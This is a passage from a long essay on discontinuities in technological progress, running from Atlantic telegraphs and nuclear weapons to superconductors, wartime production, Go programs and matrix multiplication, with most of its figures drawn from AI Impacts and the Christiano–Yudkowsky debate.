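The R-7's jump in range looks much less sudden when compared with earlier rockets. The German V-2 had a range of about 320 kilometers in 1944, and the Soviet R-5 reached about 1,200 in 1953. At that growth rate, about 15 percent a year, rockets would have reached 2,575 kilometers in 1958. The R-7 flew about 6,000 kilometers in its August test, a range the trend would have reached in 1963. It was therefore about six years ahead of the trend for rockets, compared with about 500 years ahead of the trend for aircraft.

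### The Atlantic telegraphs

Before 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* (2020) tracks how fast people could send a 140-character message. The first telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, and the second, in 1866, was a jump of 1,335 years.

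Telegraphs had carried messages over land since the 1840s, far faster than any ship. A cable across the Atlantic would have carried short messages much faster than ships whenever it was laid, so, unlike with airplanes, the large jump did not depend on years of delay. The difficulty was getting a readable signal through about 2,000 miles of wire on the seabed.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable could barely carry messages. Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took 16 hours to send, and President James Buchanan's reply of 149 words took 10 hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer tried raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after about 400 messages.

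The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the message. At the pace of the Queen's message, 140 characters, or about 25 words, would have taken about four hours to send, more than 50 times faster than a ship that took nine and a half days. But Grace points out that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. At the faster pace of Buchanan's reply, the limit would have been about 3,400 words.

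AI Impacts calls the choice of 140 characters somewhat arbitrary. It also expected a jump to be more likely because the metric covers only messages across an ocean. Semaphore lines already passed messages quickly on land, but they needed towers within sight of each other, so they couldn't cross the Atlantic. The broader telecommunications record, measured as data rate times distance, has no such jump.

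Four of the ten events behind the survey's large, robust jumps are Atlantic crossings by telegraph, airplane or missile. The survey's results therefore depend a good deal on the Atlantic, where new technologies could not enter the record until they could cross the whole ocean.

### Moving into a new market

Thresholds explain why a new technology can arrive far ahead of an old one, but not why anyone pays to improve it before then. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, answers this by comparing technologies to species. A population that moves into a new environment can develop into a new species, because different traits help it survive there. Levinthal argues that the critical event in technology is usually a similar move into a new use, rather than a transformation of the technology itself. The new users want different things and may have more money to spend,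 so the technology can then develop quickly. It may eventually become good enough to replace older technologies in other markets.

On his account, progress that looks like a series of small changes to someone following a technology may look like an abrupt replacement to someone following a market it enters. The Vimy fits this account well. Ocean travelers had no use for the airplanes of 1914, but the war created a demand for bombers that could carry heavy loads over long distances, and the Vimy, one of those bombers, could also carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic.

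Levinthal's own example is wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz transmitted and detected radio waves in his laboratory in 1887, according to the timeline in Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*. Guglielmo Marconi received a message over two miles in 1896. In 1907 Lee de Forest applied for a patent on the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify signals. AT&T transmitted speech from Virginia to Paris in 1915, and regular broadcasting began in 1920. Each use had its own requirements. Hertz needed only a detectable signal across a room, ships needed long range, and telephone calls needed a steady wave that could carry a voice.

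Yet AI Impacts thinks radio was probably not a jump in message speed, since cables already carried messages almost instantly. Marconi's natural customers were ships, which previously had no way to send a message when out of sight of land and other vessels. Any record for that task would start from zero, and the survey leaves such cases out. Moving into a new market can therefore be very important without producing a measurable jump.

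Levinthal illustrated his theory with one case, the history of wireless, but Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017) counted many cases in *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving*. Exaptation is a term from biology for a feature that takes on a new function, such as feathers, which evolved for warmth and were later used for flight. The researchers studied 83 drugs that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2000, and found 430 further uses that doctors or companies had discovered by 2013. They judged 42 percent of these to be new functions rather than extensions to similar diseases.

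About 20 of the 430 uses were radical, meaning that they greatly improved the treatment of a disease that doctors had previously treated badly or not at all. About 95 percent of these were new functions. This implies that roughly one in ten new functions was radical, compared with about one in 250 of the other uses.

These figures support the idea that large advances often come from moving a technology into a distant use, but they also show that most such moves bring no dramatic improvement. They cannot show whether the advances came from the new use or from earlier neglect of the problem, because a use counted as radical only if the existing treatment was poor. Thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, also had a large effect on the results because it accounts for seven of the radical uses. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy to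 sedate him, and the complication disappeared.

*Innovation beyond intention* (He, Lee and Lee, 2024), a much larger study of 3.4 million American patents from 1980 to 2010, found a less consistent pattern. The study gave a patent a high score if it resembled the earlier patents it cited but belonged to different fields. When each patent was scored by its strongest case of borrowing, the score had no clear relationship with how disruptive the patent was. The relationship was positive when each patent was scored by its weakest case, so that all its sources had to fit the pattern for it to score highly. But the study measured disruptiveness with the same unreliable index that Chu and Evans used, so neither result deserves much weight.

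### Does research effort prevent these jumps?

Heavy spending on aircraft and rockets did not prevent jumps in the Atlantic records, and may have made them larger. In the formula for the 1919 flight, doubling the yearly gain in airplane speed without extending range any sooner would double the jump to about 700 years. Spending the money on range could instead have made the jump smaller. If airplanes had been able to cross four years earlier, it would have been about 265 years. So the effect of research depends on whether it mainly improves the metric or mainly helps the technology meet the requirement it must satisfy before it can compete.

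This is a problem for the claim that heavily researched technologies jump less. If the field is defined by the task of crossing the Atlantic quickly, it included both shipping lines and people trying to fly across, and a great deal of work had gone into it by 1919. However, the 1919 case isn't a clean test of the steady-effort claim, because the First World War had multiplied spending on aircraft within a few years. Rocket programs also grew quickly before 1957. The telegraph had less funding and depended mostly on a private company, with some government help.

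Christiano would reply that in important areas people see a new technology coming and invest before it overtakes the old one. They did so in all three cases. Investors founded the Atlantic Telegraph Company in 1856, and the British and American governments were backing it by 1857, according to the Durango Herald. Before the First World War, the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, offered a large prize for the first nonstop Atlantic flight, and several teams were preparing to compete for it in 1919. The United States was also developing intercontinental missiles, and its Atlas was first launched in the same year as the R-7.

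Despite this investment, the new technology overtook the old one by a wide margin. Airplanes became faster than liners in the first decade of the twentieth century, but none could yet cross the Atlantic. Early investment smooths a transition only if people can use the new technology while it is still mediocre, as customers could with electric light, transistors and optical fiber. A transatlantic telegraph cable could not carry messages between the continents until it was complete.

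The telegraph also counts against the idea that obviously valuable projects reliably attract money. The first transatlantic cable failed within weeks in 1858, and it took eight years to complete another that worked. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. The 1866 cable was profitable immediately, but investors did have reasons to hesitate beforehand, since the first cable had failed so quickly and the crew laying another in 1865 had lost it in mid-ocean. Cyrus Field, the American businessman who led all five attempts, kept raising money and forming companies. Grace suggests that his persistence may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years.

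### How an observer could have forecast the jumps

An observer could have anticipated all these jumps by asking what kept the new technology from competing with the older ones and how quickly it was overcoming that obstacle. In each Atlantic case, the obstacle was distance. The dates in the fourth column below assume that range kept growing by the same percentage each year, and that a crossing required about 2,000 miles of cable or 1,600 miles of flight.

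| Technology | Earlier range | Later range | Forecast crossing | Actual crossing | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Undersea telegraph | 25 miles, 1851 | About 300 miles, 1855 | About 1858 | 1858 | 2,085 |
| Airplane | 145 miles, 1909 | 628 miles, 1912 | 1914 | 1919 | 351 |
| Ballistic missile | 200 miles, 1944 | 750 miles, 1953 | 1958 | 1957 | About 500 |

The forecast for airplanes looks five years too early, but the American manufacturer Glenn Curtiss had built a flying boat for an attempt in August 1914, which was stopped by the outbreak of war. Observers could also have estimated the size of each jump. They knew that telegraph signals were far faster than ships and that airplanes were already several times as fast as liners, and they could have calculated a missile's minimum speed from the formula for ballistic range.

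These forecasts are easier to make now than at the time. Each uses only two earlier points, and a different pair could move the forecast date by years. Hindsight also helped in choosing the contest, since the telegraph could have jumped in many other markets. The missile forecast would have been especially difficult because the Soviet Union kept the R-5's range secret.

Grace suspects that the same method would work for some other jumps. For example, a line drawn through the heights reached by liquid-fueled rockets might have made the pellets that went into space in 1957 less surprising. Rockets may also explain some of the sudden changes in the land speed record.

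The method can also produce false alarms, because meeting a technical requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone will want the result. He and colleagues mention the Ford Nucleon, a 1958 concept car whose designers took the idea of nuclear propulsion from submarines. Someone who had watched reactors move from laboratories into ships might have expected cars to be next, but nobody found a practical way to manage a reactor's energy in a vehicle that small.

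## Sudden surges of effort in weapons, superconductors and wartime factories

The claim about steady effort does not cover sudden surges, such as those before the first nonstop Atlantic flight and the R-7 missile. But such surges might cause jumps. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first nuclear weapons.

### Why nuclear weapons were so powerful

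Progress in explosives became much faster after the first nuclear weapons. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), the best explosive was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight in 1945 and about 5 million times as powerful by 1960. That is a gain of about 60 percent a year.

The jump in 1945 was enormous on any plausible trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 if one assumes a linear trend or ignores early gunpowder. The comparison with TNT slightly understates the change, because it counts the whole weight of a nuclear bomb but only the filling of a conventional one.

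In about 1939, most physicists began to think an atomic bomb was plausible. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on developing one within a few years. About 90 percent of the money went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, so the surge in research spending was much smaller than the total. In the 2021 debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that the project was only a couple of percent of American spending on munitions. The project still presumably cost far more than anyone had ever spent on explosives research.

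The surge of effort is only one possible reason for the jump. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes it mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on Grace's list, stores 142. A kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules, and almost nothing falls in between. The 1945 bomb released only about one four-thousandth of the energy that its weight in uranium could have supplied, but that was still thousands of times more energy per kilogram than TNT.

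A technology with much more potential than its predecessor does not always bring a sudden jump. The first jet cars, for example, beat piston cars only narrowly. Grace thinks early nuclear weapons could not have been similarly weak, because a bomb needs a critical mass, enough material to sustain a chain reaction.

Even a poor first atomic bomb would have been a very large jump in explosive power per kilogram. A commenter on Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist. A badly made plutonium bomb can blow itself apart before most of the material reacts, and the American Davy Crockett of the early 1960s had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed roughly 25 kilograms, which made it about 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. If the bomb dropped on Nagasaki had failed and released only 500 tons' worth of energy instead of 20,000,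 it would still have been about 110 times as powerful as its weight in TNT, a jump of some 3,600 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Nobody had tried to build a fission bomb earlier because fission was discovered late. In 1930 nobody knew such a bomb was possible, so this was not neglect in the usual sense. The late discovery also helps explain why the surge of effort was so steep. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building, so there was no period in which a small program slowly grew.

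The surge in effort mostly affected when nuclear weapons arrived. Grace argues that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then very powerful ones. If the project had taken twenty years longer, the jump would have been about 6,780 years instead of 6,800. Much of the money was also spent to finish sooner. About half the cost came from enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries later built bombs for much less.

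The prospect of a jump may also have caused some of the surge in effort. A government has little reason to spend small sums on a project that yields nothing until it is complete, and in wartime it will pay a lot to finish sooner. Grace still had to accept as a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

### The cost of an explosion

Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but apparently not per dollar. AI Impacts compared early nuclear bombs with the two main ingredients of conventional explosives.

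| Explosive | Cost of the equivalent of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---:|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, production only | 16,800 |
| Early nuclear bomb, including development | 111,000 |

These figures are rough. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before takeoff, what the bomb cost, and the pilot guessed about $25 million. The last row spreads the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. The conventional prices are too low because they leave out casings and fuses. AI Impacts had no long price record to calculate a trend from, but if early nuclear bombs cost about as much as TNT, a large jump in cost is unlikely.

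This result matters for the neglect claim because armies may care more about what a given amount of destruction costs than about the weight of a bomb. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, says the case gives some support to the idea that progress is smoother on the metrics people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and usually find small ones. The case fits less well with the theory that people start each project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, so that new technologies are never suddenly excellent value. Nobody had considered a nuclear bomb in earlier years and rejected it as too expensive.

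The explosive is also only part of the cost of an attack. One airplane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while an equivalent amount of TNT needed a large fleet. Airplanes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried, so Grace suggests that the cost of delivering an explosion may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano tried to account for delivery. He estimated that the wartime bombs, including their whole development cost, cost about as much per death as conventional firebombing. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, they were about ten times cheaper. By his account, the weapon took about four years to build and another four to become much better than the alternatives. That is fast for an economy that doubled every twenty years, but it is not a jump of thousands of years of progress.

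He also argued that nuclear weapons are a special case. There are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap in density between chemical and nuclear energy. The amount of energy that fits into a given weight matters unusually much in war. A chain reaction also makes it hard to build a bomb that is worse in any way other than cost. He concluded that the case for a jump was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, so someone who generally believed in continuous progress would not have a strong prediction about them.

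One reader of the essay thought cost per ton of TNT was the wrong metric, because a single bomber could now cripple a city, which had previously taken a whole campaign. The reader suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target, which would make the change look more sudden. Others thought Christiano had overstated the military effect. The United States had a monopoly for four years, but it had few bombs and had to deliver them in slow bombers that the new jet fighters might have shot down. Another reader pointed out that purifying the material takes an enormous industrial effort, and that the change would have been even more abrupt without this obstacle.

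In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky objected that, in hindsight, one could surely draw a graph that made nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially by dividing destruction by the spending of the whole industry. This is a fair warning about Christiano's calculation, which he made knowing the outcome. Christiano's special-case argument is better, because it can also be checked against other uses of nuclear energy. Nuclear power stations draw on the same energy gap, but the weight of fuel hardly matters in a building, and Christiano notes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major jump. However, the argument would have been useless before the discovery of fission, and it leaves open how many other special cases there may be.

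### Superconductors before 1986

The second case is a rush of scientific research rather than a government program. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1911, mercury became the first known superconductor, working below 4.2 kelvin (K). By 1973, researchers had slowly raised the record temperature to about 23 K, mostly with metals and alloys, and it stayed there for 13 years. A widely accepted theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductors much above 30 K.

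J. Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller, two physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, moved from alloys containing niobium to layered oxides containing copper, as they describe in their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides* (Bednorz and Müller, 1987). Oxides are more like pottery than metal, and many do not conduct electricity at all. IBM had studied the structure of such materials for years, but for other reasons.

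Bednorz and Müller's search was small. Bednorz writes in *J. Georg Bednorz* that they began working closely together in 1983, and the University of Zurich's *K. Alex Müller* describes three years of work, 80 compounds and multiple setbacks. According to *Karl Alexander Müller*, a biography on Encyclopedia.com, their equipment was out of date until late 1985, when colleagues let Bednorz use newer machines during working hours. At about the same time, the pair switched from nickel compounds to copper ones. Bednorz then read that a French team had made an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that conducted like a metal at room temperature, but had not found superconductivity in it. He began making his own versions in January 1986, and some became superconducting at 35 K.

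Publication counts confirm that hardly anyone else was working on these materials. For *Mapping High-Temperature Superconductors*, Barth and Marx searched a large chemical database in 2006 for the family of copper oxides that includes this compound. They found about 65,000 articles and patents, only 25 of them from before 1986.

However, the count describes the method rather than the task. Physicists had been trying to raise the record temperature for decades, so by Christiano's definition this was a neglected approach within an established field. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the 1986 discovery at only 26 years, although one might expect it to be the big jump if neglect makes large leaps likely. The discovery mattered mostly because it pointed to a new kind of material.

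### The rush and the larger jump

The big jump came months later, in March 1987, when a team led by Maw-Kuen Wu and Paul Chu reported that a related compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, was superconducting at 93 K. The team had replaced lanthanum with yttrium, whose atoms are smaller. This was also a practical breakthrough, because the compound could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and costs much less than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

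AI Impacts assumed a linear trend. Between 1911 and 1986 the record had risen by 30.8 K, or 0.41 K a year, so the jump was:

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

As with ships, the size of the jump depends on the choice of curve. An exponential trend through the same two earlier points grows by about 2.8 percent a year, and measured against it the jump shrinks to about 34 years. The 1986 discovery was only about two years early on that trend, because the record had not risen since 1973. A rise from 35 K to 93 K within a year is striking on any scale, but it counts as a large jump only against the linear trend.

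Contemporary accounts clearly describe a surge in research. Europhysics News (1988) describes a "world-wide research stampede," and *The first five years of high-Tc superconductivity*, a review from IBM, calls it a "gold rush." Pendlebury (1988), in *On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami*, counts several hundred papers on superconductivity in the first months of 1987. By the end of March 1988, other researchers had cited Bednorz and Müller's paper nearly 1,000 times, and the paper on the 93 K compound almost as often. Barth and Marx found that publications on this family of copper oxides peaked in about 1989.

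It is harder to say whether the surge caused the jump. Wu and Chu's paper appeared less than six months after Bednorz and Müller's, so they must have done the work when the rush had barely begun. Most of the papers from 1987 to 1990 came afterward, and many were a response to the jump. The jump itself came from a few groups that had read Bednorz and Müller's paper early and knew what to try. Although annual publication counts place the jump during the surge, it happened near the start, judging by the number of people at work in January 1987.

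A slower search might not have made the jump much smaller, either. The compound's working temperature depends on its chemistry, however many people are looking for it. If nobody had found it or broken the record until 2007, it would still have been a jump of about 120 years. But a slower search might first have found materials that work at 50 K or 70 K, splitting the jump into several steps. Grace wondered why the least surprising of the new materials came first, and guessed that there were many unsurprising ones and that a substance becomes famous only if it is discovered before something more exciting.

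### The record since 1987

The rush quickly brought more progress. The record reached 105 K within about a year of the 93 K result and 133 K in 1993. AI Impacts reports that the record rose by 0.41 K a year before the rush and 5.7 K a year afterward. The later rate covers the years up to 2015, and its last data point is a compound of hydrogen and sulfur that superconducts only under enormous pressure.

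At normal pressure, the record temperature has risen much more slowly since 1993. That year's record stood until 2026, when researchers in Texas reached 151 K, according to Sabine's Newsletter. The gain since 1986 averages 2.9 K a year, but about 84 percent of it came in the first seven years. The 18 K added since then averages about half a degree a year, close to the pace before 1986.

Research effort fell much less than progress did. By 2006, publications on the main family of copper oxides were 70 to 80 percent below their peak, but still far above the handful from before 1986. Many of those researchers were trying to explain the materials or make useful wires from them, rather than raise the record. Even so, the busiest decades in the field's history brought neither steady small gains nor jumps in the record at normal pressure. Christiano's averaging argument depends on there being many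 small improvements to find, and that does not seem to have been true for this metric.

### American factories in the Second World War

Wartime factories had many small improvements to make. Researchers can also use their records to test cause and effect, which peacetime records do not allow because low prices can raise production, and production usually grows too steadily to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

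Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the war to get around both problems. American defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of events on the battlefield, not because weapons had become cheap. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Production of many weapons then leveled off or fell while the war continued, so experience and time were less closely correlated than usual.

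The researchers assembled three sets of data. The most detailed gives the monthly hours of labor needed per unit for 152 series, mostly for particular aircraft at particular plants, plus a few kinds of ship and 23 Ford products. The second, drawn partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives, gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products. The third consists of ten indexes of contract prices. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience (total units made so far) and how much with a steady trend that would have continued anyway.

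| Data | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of experience | Share from experience | Share from the time trend |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labor per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

The version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two shares as roughly similar. A surge in orders therefore seems to make costs fall faster, but it accounted for only part of the decline.

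The estimates are most reliable for labor. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the military has its own time trend. The researchers also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before the war, although no plausible estimate raised the share of the time trend above about 70 percent. They had no figures for research on each product, so if research grew along with production, some of the improvement attributed to production experience may have come from research.

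It is harder to tell whether costs fell smoothly. The best example is the M-20, a Ford armored car. Production began in May 1943, peaked at about 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labor hours per car fell more or less continuously throughout. But for each of the 523 products, costs are recorded at only two dates, so a sudden drop would look the same as a gradual one. The contract indexes average many products, which hides sudden changes in any one of them.

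The monthly labor figures are the only large dataset that could show jumps, but Lafond and colleagues did not look for them. Experience and the time trend together explain only about 13 percent of the month-to-month variation, so individual plants had many good and bad months around a clear trend. Labor per unit fell by an average of 6.6 percent a month, fast enough to halve it in less than a year. Some of that fall only made up for a slow start, since the first units of a new model always take unusually long to build.

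The study is also about a surge in production more than a surge in research. Factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. For example, Boeing's B-17 bomber had gone through several versions before the war, but the basic design stayed the same for all but 134 of the 6,981 mentioned in the study. Engineers refining a fixed design have little opportunity for a dramatic leap, so we can't infer from the smooth fall in the M-20's labor cost how the same surge would have affected a search for new weapons.

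### Penicillin and syphilis

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but few people worked on it until a team at Oxford purified it in about 1940. The American government then organized mass production during the war. The drug became famous, but AI Impacts found no jump in the trends for American syphilis deaths or cases.

The main reason seems to be that syphilis treatment was already improving quickly. Doctors had long used mercury, and shortly before penicillin some were deliberately infecting patients with malaria because the fever could help against the disease. For patients who completed their treatment, penicillin does not appear to have been much more effective than the arsenic drug it replaced. Its main advantage was that far more people could tolerate it. Grace and her colleagues therefore looked for a sudden drop in the total burden of treatment, including side effects,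 but found no figures. Judging from descriptions, they thought this burden had already been falling too fast for penicillin to stand out clearly.

Deaths also respond slowly to a new cure. Syphilis can kill decades after infection, so even a perfect drug would reduce deaths gradually as fewer people reached the late stages. Reported cases depend on how many people doctors test. A patient in 1944 might well have experienced penicillin as a sudden change.

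### When a surge produces a jump

With both the bomb and the 93 K superconductor, a small change in what people were working with, from chemical to nuclear energy or from lanthanum to yttrium, brought a very large gain, and researchers had found nothing useful in between. A surge of effort made them reach that gain sooner. Ford's engineers had hundreds of small savings to find on the armored car, and a surge made them find those faster. So a surge may make a jump happen sooner where a large gap exists, but it does not seem to create the gap.

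This conclusion rests on a few famous cases. Several of the ten large, robust jumps in AI Impacts' survey followed a rapid rise in spending, but nobody has counted how many such rises led to no jump. Failed crash programs leave fewer records and attract fewer historians. Without a count of the rises that led to no jump, one can't say whether a surge makes a jump more likely or only makes it happen earlier.

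Effort often rises before a major advance because people can see that they are getting close. If any such rise can be called a surge, almost no jump in a well-funded field will count against the steady-effort claim. A tester can prevent this by setting a threshold in advance, such as a tenfold rise within five years, and applying it to effort on the task rather than on the winning method. The result still depends on how the task is defined. The Manhattan Project would probably meet the threshold if the task is developing explosives, but not if it is fighting a war, because the project took only a couple of percent of the munitions budget. Work on copper oxides multiplied many times over between 1986 and 1987, but the wider search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures was already 75 years old, and nobody has shown how much that search had grown by the time Wu and Chu made their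 discovery.

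## Chess, Go, matrix multiplication and recent AI models

Computer programs are easier to compare across decades than ships or explosives, because an old program and a new one can play each other or attempt the same problem. Several computing problems therefore have unusually good numerical records. They range from games that a few hobbyists worked on to AI systems that companies spend billions of dollars on.

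### Chess programs

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against each other on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player with a 200-point Elo lead should score 76 percent, and one with a 400-point lead should score 91 percent. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so if a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow by the same percentage each year.

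AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best rating worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest irregularity was a jump worth four years in 2008, partly because the Swedish association that compiles the ratings had moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory. In the same update, Deep Rybka 3 overtook its predecessor at the top of the list. The average program gained about 120 points, and the jump was larger by roughly the same amount on the Swedish list than on other lists that had kept their old hardware. The rest of the jump probably came from better software.

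The most famous event in computer chess, the 1997 defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue, does not appear as a jump in the Swedish list of machine ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating on that list passed the best human rating only in 2006. A six-game match is weak evidence of which player is stronger overall. But the list covers programs on standard hardware, and Deep Blue ran on specially built chips, so the list can't show how far ahead of the trend Deep Blue was. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the chess trend would show a small jump for Deep Blue and another for the programs of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list is a poor test of either guess, since DeepMind's programs used special hardware too.

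Chess is a fairly good fit for the claim that heavily researched technologies improve with fewer sudden jumps. Alan Turing published a chess program in 1951, and for decades afterward many people regarded the game as a test of machine intelligence. But nobody has counted the programmers who worked on chess, so the claim that it was heavily researched rests on its reputation.

### How far ahead was AlphaZero?

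Go attracted fewer programmers than chess, and its record is less complete. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In their 2021 discussion, Christiano and colleagues argued about whether these wins broke the trend.

Christiano first measured progress in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached the level of a strong amateur by 2012. By DeepMind's figures, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. That is close to the gain expected from the trend over about four years.

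The bigger advance came with AlphaZero, DeepMind's next system. Christiano estimated that it gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power and concluded that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule. (The paper he used describes AlphaGo Zero, a slightly earlier program that also learned by playing against itself.)

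Yudkowsky distrusted the unit and suspected that somebody had searched for a scale on which AlphaGo looked predictable. He asked what the chess record would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He thought that going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 were as strong as their rank suggested, since they might have earned it under narrow conditions such as timed games. He found a level eight stones above AlphaGo hard to believe, because he thought even a perfect player might fail to beat Lee Sedol after giving him a nine-stone handicap.

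Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed difference of 230 Elo points, and that the Go trend came from a report written before AlphaGo's matches. He then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, roughly five years earlier:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

At least two of those years came from better hardware during play. Ratings from a program's games against versions of itself also tend to exaggerate differences at the top. These corrections gave seven to nine years, but Christiano's overall best guess was about ten, which he admitted was "just a lot bigger than 5."

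So Yudkowsky's complaint about the unit was worth making, although the trend was not constructed in hindsight. The new estimate lies at the threshold for a moderate jump, and small changes in the inputs can move it across. At 230 points a year, for example, the first calculation gives nine years instead of 11. In absolute terms the advance was huge. Ten years of progress at 200 points a year is a lead of 2,000 points. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, AlphaZero's odds against the program the trend predicted were about 100,000 to 1.

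Christiano attributed the jump in Go performance to "extremely little investment in playing better go." He also said that even the AlphaGo prototype had involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt. Both statements are plausible, but he gave no figures for people or money. If they are right, effort on Go was low for decades and then rose steeply, so this case is not evidence against the claim that steady effort leads to fewer sudden jumps.

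In the same debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he thought AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with existing AI technology, yet had still broken the trend in Go. The new-use claim would predict this, because researchers had developed large neural networks mainly for other tasks, such as recognizing images. We therefore can't tell from Go whether the jump came from earlier neglect, DeepMind's sudden investment or the use of a technique that had matured elsewhere.

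### AlexNet and a two-year trend

AlexNet, one of the networks that made this technique famous, won the 2012 ImageNet competition for labeling pictures. It mislabeled 16.4 percent of the images, while every other team in the competition's first three years mislabeled at least 25 percent.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of progress at the previous rate, assuming the error rate had been falling linearly. The estimate is four years on a logarithmic scale and six using the reciprocal of the error rate. The last two scales are more reasonable, because reducing an error rate from 2 percent to 1 is probably harder than reducing it from 50 percent to 49.

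None of these figures reaches ten years, but the earlier trend consists of only two competitions. Many different curves fit two points, and a slightly better or worse winner in 2010 would have greatly changed the rate of progress before AlexNet. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that image recognition progressed smoothly. Christiano considered it a prototype that changed researchers' views very quickly, and error rates don't measure that change.

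### Fifty-seven years of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication has a much longer record. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example in graphics and AI. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because just writing down the answer takes about n² steps (Quanta Magazine, *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, 2024).

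In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works on large matrices, because each can be divided into a two-by-two table of smaller ones, which can be multiplied the same way. Doubling the matrix width n then multiplies the work by seven, so the total grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

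*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the records since then. The exponent fell to 2.3755 by 1990 and then almost stopped falling. The next improvement on the list came in 2010, and by 2024 the record was 2.3713. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

Between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by 0.00414, or about 0.00012 a year. The size of the jump at that rate is:

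(2.37134 − 2.25) / 0.0001217 − 2 ≈ 995 years

This is one of the largest jumps in any technology when measured in years, but that measurement depends almost entirely on the starting date. The figures below, calculated from Zadeh's list, compare this jump with two earlier steps.

| Step | Fall in exponent | Period used for the prior rate | Jump in years |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1979 to 1981 | 0.258 | 1969–1979 | 92 |
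| 1986 to 1990 | 0.104 | 1969–1986 | 1 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 0.121 | 1969–2024 | 13 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 0.121 | 1990–2024 | 995 |

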